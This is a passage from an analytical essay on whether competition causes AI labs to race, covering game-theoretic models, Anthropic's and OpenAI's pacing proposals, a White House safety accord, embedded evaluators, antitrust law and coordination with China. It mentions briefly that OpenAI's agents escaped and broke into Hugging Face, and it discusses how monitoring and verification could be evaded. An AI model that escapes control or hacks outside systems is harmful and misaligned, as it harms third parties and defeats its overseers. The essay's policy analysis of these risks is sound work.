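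Customers have a reason to abandon an agent that disobeys them, but much less reason to abandon one that harms somebody else. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's own customers were unaffected. Liability can cover harm to outsiders, but it often comes late, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. Kitson notes that Meta agreed in August to pay billions of dollars to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children. By then, both products had been in use for well over a decade.

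Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks the danger is small and denies that anyone is forcing the labs to hurry. In July he called talk of the end of humanity "complete nonsense" in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), and said scaring people away from AI was the greater danger. In August he said labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. By mid-September he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, according to *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026).

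The journalist Ezra Klein then asked Huang about the pressure that the AI companies' staff had described. Huang replied that no one was pushing the labs to ship untested products, and that a lab shouldn't ship a product that isn't ready (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*). He is right that nobody orders a lab to hurry, but a lab that waits can lose customers, staff and investors, which is the pressure that the second premise describes. Huang also said that labs have to shut down if they cannot contain their experiments, a rule that, applied strictly, could slow AI more than most of the proposals he dislikes.

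Nvidia sells chips to many of the competing labs, so a slowdown could reduce its sales. Nvidia's Jensen Huang promised 400,000 more AI chips on the same September day that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang's financial interest doesn't make him wrong, and the executives who want a slowdown have interests too.

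Huang's prediction that AI labs will shift most of their effort from capability to verification could test the coordination argument. He said that most labs put 80 percent of their effort into capability, while Nvidia puts about 80 percent into verification. If the labs made this shift without an agreement or a new law, competition would be a much weaker obstacle to safety than the argument assumes.

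These denials matter because racing is a coordination failure only if all the racers would prefer to slow down together. If Meta's leaders really prefer the present pace, the race that includes Meta isn't a coordination failure. There may still be one among the other companies, and Meta's refusal may be one reason they keep racing. But inspections and mutual promises can reassure only companies that want to slow down, and the rest would have to be persuaded or compelled.

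Views can also differ within a company. Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the staff statement a few weeks before Zuckerberg published an essay opposing delays.

### The case that speed saves lives

In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg writes that he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, had hoped to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century, and now expect this to be possible much sooner. He thinks the long-term answer to risks from new science is to accelerate science. Huang similarly credits fast progress with making AI more reliable. Wccftech quotes him as saying the industry solved "grounding", or tying a model's answers to real information, by advancing quickly.

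One can estimate how much a delay would have to improve safety to be worthwhile. Suppose that AI will eventually prevent a million deaths a year, so that a year's delay would result in a million more deaths. Since the world has about 8 billion people, the delay would save as many lives as it loses, on average, if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 1 in 8,000. If AI would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, the delay would have to lower that chance by 1 in 133, or 0.75 percentage points. Both figures would be smaller if the estimate included future generations, who would never be born if everyone died.

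The argument from cures is therefore strongest for people who think delay would barely improve safety. Someone who thinks a year of safety research would cut the risk by several percentage points can accept everything Zuckerberg says about cures and still want to wait. He also argues that delay could itself be dangerous if it let foreign developers take the lead.

The loss of life might also be smaller than this calculation suggests. A limit on training new frontier models would not stop medical researchers from using existing ones. Zuckerberg himself wants drug regulators to change their testing and approval procedures to keep up with AI. If those procedures delay new treatments more than discovery does, a few months' delay in training new models would lead to fewer deaths.

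### What one developer can achieve by slowing down

Zuckerberg opposes the slowdown, but his essay contains some of the best evidence for the second premise. He writes that rivals copy innovations within months and that even a two-month lead is incredibly valuable. He also says that once AI can improve itself, a lab that doesn't devote substantial computing power to self-improvement "will inherently fall behind."

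If the leading lab is two months ahead and pauses, the frontier stops advancing for about two months, until the next lab overtakes it. The delay might be somewhat longer in practice, because rivals would have one fewer new model to copy and some of them might slow down too. If a lab that is behind pauses, the frontier doesn't slow at all. So each lab acting alone can do little to slow the frontier.

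Meta's delay of Muse shows that a company can survive a pause of several months. It is weaker evidence about pausing frontier development, because a company can hold back a product while its researchers keep developing the next model.

The claim that a developer loses a lot by slowing down alone is more open to dispute. Katja Grace, who had surveyed more than 550 AI researchers, argued in Time in 2023 that AI is unlike a classic arms race, in which one side can always get ahead and win, because the winner may be the AI itself. She compared developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Each person may think, "I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob," but anyone who sprints may drown everyone.

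Grace returned to the point in 2026 in *ai as a trojan horse race*, a post on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet. She pointed out that people can race even when winning isn't worth it, so the fact that they are racing doesn't prove that racing is worthwhile. She compared this to several cities dragging wooden horses through their gates, each without knowing whether its own horse contains treasure or enemy soldiers. A city has no reason to bring in the biggest horse just because other cities are bringing in theirs.

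Tan (2025) replies to this kind of argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Like Dziuda, Tan argues that a lab cannot escape a catastrophe by losing the race. Suppose the prize is worth 100, deploying AI costs 10, the loser gets nothing, and the AI has a 50% chance of being safe whoever deploys it.

| | Catastrophe costs each lab 1,000 | Catastrophe costs each lab 10,000 |
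|---|---|---|
| The lab deploys first | −460 | −4,960 |
| Its rival deploys first | −500 | −5,000 |
| Advantage of deploying first | 40 | 40 |

The advantage stays at 40 however bad the catastrophe is, because the same expected loss appears in both rows. When a catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000, a lab has a reason to deploy before its rival if the prize is worth more than 20, but it expects a net gain only if the prize is worth more than 1,020. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe makes this region larger.

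This result depends on the chance of safe AI being exactly the same whichever lab deploys it. If a rival with nobody chasing it would take more care, a lab makes everyone safer by dropping out. In the example, dropping out becomes the better choice if it raises the chance of safe AI from 50 percent to more than 54 percent. The worse the catastrophe, the smaller the rise needed to undo Tan's conclusion. If the loss from a catastrophe is 10,000, a rise to just over 50.4 percent is enough.

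Tan also considers a lab that thinks it is safer than its rival, as Grace's sprinter does. Suppose the lab believes its own AI has a 55 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has 50 percent, and it counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000. The difference in safety then adds 50 to the value of going first, which Tan calls a "saviour premium". The premium is largest for people who fear a catastrophe most, and Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, though at least one of them must be wrong.

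Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that a lab's rival will deploy AI if the lab doesn't. Grace thinks people give up too early on changing what the rival does. Both can be right, because they are answering different questions. A lab has little to gain from holding back if it is certain its rival will go ahead, but it should try to persuade the rival to wait if that could work.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives two reasons why racing is a mistake. In its example, each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the dangers of a race reduce the 2 to 1. Each side would still do better by racing whatever the other did, because 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0, so their other reason matters more here.

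They argue that a small lead may not let the winner dominate, since rivals can steal its models or sabotage its data centres. That could make racing alone worth less than 3, in which case each side would want to hold back as long as the other did. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) reaches that conclusion about states racing to build superintelligence, and calls the situation a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game.

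### Can competing states supply the common rule?

Chesterman calls it a "tragedy" that interest in regulating AI is lowest among those with the most power to do it and highest among those with the least. He attributes this partly to the shift of AI research from universities to companies, and partly to most governments worrying more about regulating too much than too little, because strict rules might drive innovation elsewhere. He notes that no major jurisdiction had banned work on general AI, either because the threat did not seem immediate or because the research would move to another jurisdiction.

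Under regulatory competition, a country that adopts a strict rule alone may lose investment to countries with laxer rules, and it gains little safety if the dangerous work moves abroad. If every country adopted the rule, companies could not move to a laxer country. So even if all governments would prefer strict rules everywhere, each might still keep its own rules loose.

Some evidence suggests that this happens. Chatham House, a London think tank, reports that France and Germany cited competitiveness when they pushed to weaken the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The British government promised to regulate AI but then concentrated on attracting American investment. Many poorer countries put access to chips and models ahead of strict regulation. Zuckerberg appeals to the same fear when he warns that delaying American releases by even a month could endanger the country's leadership.

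The two countries that matter most have further reasons to avoid a treaty. The United States can regulate its own companies without one, so it gains little from signing. According to Chatham House, China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models' confidential training and weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Scott Alexander warned that safety campaigners would mostly slow the United States while people elsewhere went fast, an objection Grace answers in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*.

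Competition has not stopped regulation altogether. The EU, China and California have all adopted rules, and many of the leading companies have their headquarters in California. Companies cannot easily escape product rules by moving, since a company that leaves Europe must still obey EU law to sell there. They could more easily escape a limit on how fast they may train new models by training them in another country. Regulatory competition therefore does the most damage to rules that would slow the development of frontier models, and it explains less about delays to ordinary duties such as documenting a model.

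It also explains only some of the missing rules in the United States. The White House cited competitiveness, but senators' disagreements over a safety bill could arise just as easily in a country with no foreign rival.

Climate policy is the usual comparison. Juvshik, a philosopher then at Clemson University, noted in 2023 that the Paris Agreement is voluntary and that the United Nations cannot enforce it. If the EU and China cut their emissions, the United States and India can benefit without cutting their own. The dangers of AI, like those of greenhouse gases, spread beyond the country that causes them.

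The comparison makes AI look harder to govern in some ways and easier in others.

- Every country emits greenhouse gases, whereas a small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build frontier AI. Fewer governments would have to agree.
- Cutting emissions can be expensive, but it doesn't usually hand a rival a military advantage. A government that slows its AI companies may fear exactly that.
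- Officials can estimate emissions from the fuel a country burns. Chesterman calls AI an amorphous term by comparison, although inspectors could count the chips that developers use.
- Decades of measurements show that the climate is warming. The worst dangers of AI are still forecasts, and people disagree about them much more.

Chesterman also compares AI with nuclear energy. Governments negotiated the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, while people were still suffering from the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. AI has caused nothing comparable. Chatham House thinks lasting international rules may come only after a crisis makes inaction worse than cooperation.

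Companies could try to agree on limits without waiting for a treaty, but they might still need a government's permission, because competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing on output or release dates. Huang said he had never before heard chief executives ask for antitrust relief so they could pace themselves.

### Safety research as a public good

Competition could also reduce the amount of safety research, even if nobody cut corners on any particular model. Economists call something a public good if nobody can be kept from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. A published safety finding fits that description quite well.

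Suppose a finding would cost 10 to produce and be worth 6 to each of three labs. A lab that pays for it alone loses 4, so none does, although the finding is worth 18 in all. If they split the cost equally, each pays about 3.3 and gains about 2.7. But if two labs pay 5 each, the third can pay nothing and gain the full 6. Each lab therefore has a reason to let the others pay, and the research may never happen.

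The total of 18 covers only the labs. If the finding were worth another 100 to the public, the labs' calculations would not change. Governments and charities fund research partly for this reason, and they funded some of the safety papers at the main conferences.

Juvshik compares AI to a city subway that everyone wants but nobody wants to pay for. AI products are poor examples of public goods, because a company can refuse access to people who don't pay, as a subway does with ticket gates. Safety research is closer to a public good, but it still differs from one in several ways.

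A lab can keep its findings secret. Suppose a safety finding costs 10 to discover and, if kept secret, is worth 12 to each of three labs because customers prefer the safer product. Each lab then makes the discovery itself, and together they spend 30 on knowledge they could have had for 10. Secrecy here causes duplicated research instead of a shortage. It can also leave a smaller lab that cannot afford the research with a less safe model.

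Some safety research is also profitable for the lab that does it. If the lab gains another 5 from a better product, its total gain is 11, so it will cover the cost of 10 without help. Human feedback research was profitable in this way for chatbots, and Zuckerberg expects trust to be one of the main differences between good AI products and others. Competition may therefore encourage research that makes a model pleasant and reliable to use, but produce too little research on rare disasters that no customer would notice in advance.

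A further difference is that a finding protects nobody until labs apply it. One lab can produce a method for all three, but each lab must spend its own time and computing power to apply it. Suppose each careless lab has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful lab has none.

| Careful labs | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 27% |
| 1 of 3 | 19% |
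| 2 of 3 | 10% |
| 3 of 3 | 0% |

One generous lab could have paid for the original finding on everyone's behalf, but a single careless lab keeps everyone exposed. Funding more research would therefore solve only part of the problem. For example, it would not have led OpenAI to switch on its monitoring software in July.

### What would remain with a single developer?

Several parts of the gap would remain even if one company built all frontier AI and had no rival at home or abroad, so competition cannot be its only cause.

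The developer and its regulators would still not know how people would use a new system, so they would still face the Collingridge dilemma. Legislators, agencies and courts would still take time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that some necessary changes are social, such as writing laws through public debate and adapting institutions, and that better AI cannot speed these up indefinitely.

Safety research would be hard even without competition. In Tan's model, the chance that AI is safe after *τ* years of research is 1 − e^(−*λτ*), where *λ* measures how quickly researchers learn. If *λ* is about 0.35, the remaining risk halves every two years, so the chance of safety is 50 percent after two years, 75 percent after four and 97 percent after ten. Nobody has measured *λ* for real AI, and the risk probably wouldn't fall so steadily. But a developer with no rival would still have to choose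 between waiting and accepting the risk.

A company might not wait until its AI is safe to deploy. Suppose it can deploy now, with an 80 percent chance of winning 100 and a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs it *L*, or wait ten years and win 100 safely. If its owners value money 10 percent less for each year they wait, the safe prize is worth only about 35 to them today, so they will deploy now unless *L* is more than about 226. They might do so even if the damage to everyone else were a thousand times *L*, because they don't count that damage.

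When a decision harms people who have no part in it, economists call that harm an externality. A developer that doesn't take such harm into account may go too fast, even if it has no competitors. An agreement among developers wouldn't solve this, since they could all agree on a pace that suited them and endangered everyone else. Liability or regulation could make developers take the harm into account.

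A lone developer would have more time to study each model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study AI at any given level of ability before something stronger replaces it. Supporters of racing answer that safety researchers need the stronger models, so some of the lost time with weaker ones would be of little use. But a developer without rivals could build a stronger model early and still study it before starting on the next.

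The single-developer test helps show what competition causes, but it is a poor plan for governing AI because removing competition could make some dangers worse. Zuckerberg argues that the most dangerous outcome would be a single superintelligence that no other system could check. A sole developer would also have no rivals that might win its customers with a safer product.

### Dividing the gap

One could use the time horizon to estimate roughly how much of the gap is due to competition. Suppose that researchers need 12 months to produce a reliable safeguard. The horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so it doubles 3.3 times before the safeguard is ready. If a lone developer's slower pace doubled it every 7 months, it would double only 1.7 times. Competition would then account for 1.6 of the 3.3 doublings, or about half the gap. The 7 months is an assumption, so the real share could be much larger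 or smaller.

A serious estimate would treat each cause separately.

| Cause of the gap | Does it need competition? | Evidence that could size it |
|---|---|---|
| Labs cut testing short to keep up | Yes | Testing times when a rival was about to release a model, compared with other times |
| Labs leave shared research to others | Yes | Whether labs' total safety spending rises when they agree to share costs |
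| States avoid strict rules for fear of losing investment | Yes, between states | Whether rules are laxer where companies can easily move |
| Developers ignore harm to outsiders | No | Whether testing increases when liability rises and rivals stay the same |
| Legislatures, agencies and courts are slow | No | Delays in fields where nobody was racing |
| Nobody foresees the effects | Mostly no | Time from release to discovery for harms that nobody had a reason to hide |
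| Safety problems are hard | No | Progress by university researchers who have no product to release |

Most of the evidence about competition would have to come from the companies. They know when they finished training each model, how long they tested it and whether anyone shortened the tests because of a rival. An outside investigator with access to the companies' records could compare decisions within one company, which would be better than comparing companies that differ in many other ways.

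Competition can't explain the whole gap, because the ozone table and the Delaney Clause became outdated without a race. Rivalry may have contributed to OpenAI's mistakes in July, but the company's published account doesn't establish that. Coordination failure better explains why companies keep training more capable models while these problems remain unsolved. Several of the people who make that decision say they would slow down if their competitors did, but others, including Zuckerberg, say they wouldn't.

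## Can AI developers slow down together?

Attempts to slow AI down test whether competition keeps developers racing. If it does, companies should ask for joint limits stricter than any they adopt alone, whereas companies whose leaders simply prefer speed should resist even limits that also bind their rivals.

A lab's public support for caution is weak evidence that it would slow down. In the two-lab example where each lab loses 500 in a catastrophe, a lab that goes Fast has an expected payoff of −18 if its rival is Careful and −60 if its rival is also Fast. It gains 42 by persuading its rival to be Careful, so it has a reason to praise caution even if it doesn't intend to practise it. An action that sets the lab back is better evidence, as long as a lab that wanted to race would not have taken it anyway.

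### The pause letter of 2023

In an open letter published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose one if the labs did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

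No leading lab agreed to pause. Google announced in May that it was training its next large model, Gemini, and in July Musk launched his own AI company, xAI. Musk may have wanted a joint pause but been unwilling to stay out of AI development without one. He may also have wanted his competitors to pause so that he could catch up.

The letter was a poor test of coordination because few lab leaders wanted the pause. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, and compares research on the dangers of the 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

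### From a staff statement to a three-step plan

By July 2026, many people inside the labs wanted at least the option of slowing down. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helps establish common knowledge that developers may need ways to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. This matters in an assurance game because each lab's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Senior scientists can now see which of their counterparts at other labs share their worry. But they gave up little by signing, and most of them don't decide when their company trains a model.

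Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." Within weeks, OpenAI partly stopped on its own. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after the escape that led to the Hugging Face incident. A lab can evidently stop alone for a while, at least after a failure that alarms its leaders.

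The pause may not have been much of a sacrifice. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of the new GPT-6 Astra model had strained OpenAI's computing power so much that the company stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan. A company short of computing power gives up less by pausing training, because it can use the idle machines to serve customers. Siddiqui also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, though the rivals might not agree.

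Amodei published his first essay on pacing the next day, 12 September. He proposed three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order.

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. These outside assessors check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process.
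2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Embedding evaluators does the least to slow a company down, and the two steps that limit speed depend on others. A company would make the same choice if it wanted to slow down but feared its rivals, or if it only wanted to look cautious. But embedded evaluators may learn trade secrets and report misconduct, so a company that planned to break its promises would have a reason to keep them out.

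Altman backed the idea within two days. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that he expected shifting focus to safety to have downsides, but thought they were worth accepting to maintain confidence in US companies. Neither he nor the other chief executives who sided with Amodei had to give anything up to agree.

### The White House accord

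On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They agreed that developers of frontier models should set up four layers of control.

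1. Staff monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that it does not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

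The executives also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and accepted that Congress or regulators might eventually turn the measures into binding rules. Until then, a company that ignores the accord faces no penalty under it. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), he was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but did not say who would sit on it.

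None of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company may train or release models, so Zuckerberg and Huang could sign it without changing their minds about a slowdown. If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, the accord does little to help, because it hardly changes what a company gains by racing. If they are in an assurance game, outside auditors could help by showing each company that the others are being careful. But each company's auditors report to its own board, so its rivals may learn little from them.

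Supporters of the accord disagreed about what it had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. On the same day, OpenAI announced products meant to make AI more persistent, capable and independent, and the New York Times reported that the company's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from staff months before the first hacks. If the newspaper is right, OpenAI's leaders did not listen to staff who were already doing part of what the accord's second layer requires.

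Altman also said that OpenAI would put off its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay could spare the company some pressure from public shareholders. Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay was less of a sacrifice than it sounds.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) followed his plan with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines American legislation and describes some measures that Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law. The company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay,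 calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Amodei would extend it if necessary.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research. Amodei aims to slow recursive self-improvement. But he proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially.

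Anthropic's own rule is a 14-day wait, but it has asked for a law requiring 60 to 90 days. This difference is some of the best evidence that the pacing problem is a coordination failure. A company that cared only about speed would not ask for a rule so much stricter than its own, and one that wanted the longer wait whatever its rivals did could adopt it now. Anthropic behaves like a company that would accept a longer wait if others had to accept it too. The evidence would be stronger if the law looked likely to pass, since a company risks little by asking for a strict rule that Congress probably won't adopt.

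How much Anthropic gave up depends on what one counts. Amodei called the six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months and released its next model six weeks late, it would lose nearly half its lead in released products, but much less of its lead in research, which continued during the delay. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's price is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors expected the delay to be expensive.

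Anthropic's staffing decision is easier to recognize as a sacrifice. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment and related work. Those teams advance capability, and a company that was only pretending to slow down would probably leave their staff in place.

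Anthropic had held back once before. In an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that the company delayed its first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the new technology was. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic did not release Claude until March 2023. The delay gave Anthropic more time to study its model, but it did not stop the race that ChatGPT set off.

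OpenAI responded to the November announcement within hours, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman said the limits could rise as people became more capable and gained confidence in safety measures. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both men want the labs to agree on these limits and to require safeguards before each increase.

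OpenAI's proposal would limit how capable AI may become, whereas Anthropic's delay affected how fast it gets there. A company could therefore support the proposal and continue at full speed until its models approached the limit. Altman and Brockman also wrote that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. A matching delay by OpenAI would have been better evidence that one lab's caution leads others to slow down.

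The labs may also struggle to agree on any limit. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed. It predicts that OpenAI will soon discover how hard it is to pace the technology, let alone get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

### How much time the delays would buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the model to estimate the effect of Anthropic's measures. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's latest model to estimate how long such a period would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI).

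| Measure | Milestone it delays | Modelled delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
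| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The pretraining delay has such a small effect because it happens only once and postpones one training run while other research continues. The run can use methods that researchers discover in those six weeks, which makes up for part of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low.

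The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to one model after another. But Gould and Bostock explain that researchers keep working during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

As a simplification, suppose each new model lets researchers work *r* times as fast as the one before. If they wait *w* days before using a new model, they get as much done with the old one as they would in *w*/*r* days with the new one. They therefore lose *w* × (1 − 1/*r*) days.

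| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old | Days lost in a 14-day wait | Days lost in a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2.3 | 10 |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 | 20 |
| 2 times | 7 | 30 |
| Research stops during the wait | 14 | 60 |

The delays add up because a model that arrives late makes its successor late too. Over six generations, each 1.5 times as fast as the last, the shorter wait would cause a total delay of 28 days and the longer one 120 days. The total delay can therefore be longer than a single wait, even though researchers lose only part of the time in each wait.

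In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) multiplies six generations by 14 days to get 84 days. He generously assumes that no progress happens during the wait, as in the last row of the table. Gould and Bostock estimate 37 days, less than half his figure.

All these figures are uncertain. Lifland's are medians of wide distributions, and both sets of estimates rely on the same group's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland's results for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, but Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. The frontier would also slow less if one company waited while rivals only a few months behind did not.

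Amodei hoped that pacing would provide "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. The 126-day delay from a 60-day wait is about a third of a year. That might give developers enough time to deal with one failure like the OpenAI incident, in which 106 days passed between the first unauthorized message and the company's description of its new controls. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of waiting beyond 14 adds about two days of delay. If that rate continued, gaining a whole year would take a wait of roughly six months.

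### Antitrust law

Companies that wanted a six-month wait could not agree on one among themselves without legal risk. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to produce less, and judges have been unsympathetic to safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price because it thought low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful, and the case for joint pacing depends on a similar argument.

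Judges have reason to be wary of agreements between AI developers to slow down, because companies can also agree to slow down safety work. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring not to compete in developing pollution controls.

The companies have two safer options: they can lobby together for a law, since a limit imposed by the government requires no agreement between them, or each can decide to slow down on its own. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, recommends pressing the labs to pause or pace themselves aggressively within 6 to 12 months, without government involvement. He expects AI to accelerate AI research dramatically in 2027, and thinks federal action is a promising goal only after an incident roughly ten times as severe as the Hugging Face one. A law that frees companies to slow down together might therefore arrive after the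 period when they most needed it, which is another case of the pacing problem. But if the labs decide separately, none of them gets the binding promise from its rivals that many say they need.

### Verification

Even if developers decided separately to slow down, this would reassure rivals only if somebody could check it. StanislavKrym (2026) shared the news of one such delay on a discussion site, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked whether it was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and be about to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception.

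Embedded evaluators could better confirm that a company had delayed a training run. They would need to see the schedule the company had before it announced the delay, and could then check its computing records to make sure the run had not started. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and he regards them as the key to verifying any commitment about pace.

The 14-day wait would be harder to check. An evaluator would have to decide whether a model advances the frontier and whether a given project is capability research. Some projects serve both capability and safety, as training on human feedback did. An engineer could also get around the wait by asking the new model for advice and typing the resulting code by hand. An evaluator who works alongside the staff would be more likely to notice this than an auditor who visits once a year, but neither could watch everybody.

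Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors have legal powers, while evaluators invited by a company depend on it for access. The company can also limit what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR's report on Anthropic's research speed, so rivals might never see the evidence that the company was keeping its word. Amodei's proposed law would make access compulsory, which would at least prevent a company from ending it after a bad report.

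Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power companies may use for AI research. Amodei would instead let the government block models that present an unacceptable risk, under a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports giving the government that power but thinks officials could not avoid contested judgements, because the science of assessing risk is too immature. A cap would leave them less to judge. They would still have to decide what counts as research, but they could measure how much computing it used.

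### China

American companies can slow down together only by as much as they are ahead, unless Chinese developers slow down too. Amodei says their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The delay of about four months estimated for the 60-day wait would fit within that lead, but the extra year or two he hopes for would fit only if the lead grew. This is partly why he wants to keep American export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips.

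Amodei doubts that anyone needs to wait much longer than that. He thinks developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the lead allows, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. They therefore disagree about China largely because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

The two governments still have only modest contact. In a footnote, Amodei welcomes the White House's steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop officials from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack, but it wouldn't limit training or let either country verify what the other's developers are doing.

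Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. The AI Futures Project earlier published a plan in which an international agreement comes before serious domestic regulation. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the group says it may be better in practice to start with domestic regulation. A country that has already restrained its own companies is more convincing to a negotiating partner than one that only promises to, though it may also have less left to offer.

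Export controls could make these negotiations harder, because Chinese officials could take them as proof that the United States wants to win the race rather than end it. But the controls also preserve the lead that gives the United States room to slow down. Amodei wants both coordination and controls. The United States could also offer to relax the controls in return for inspections.

### Should one developer stop anyway?

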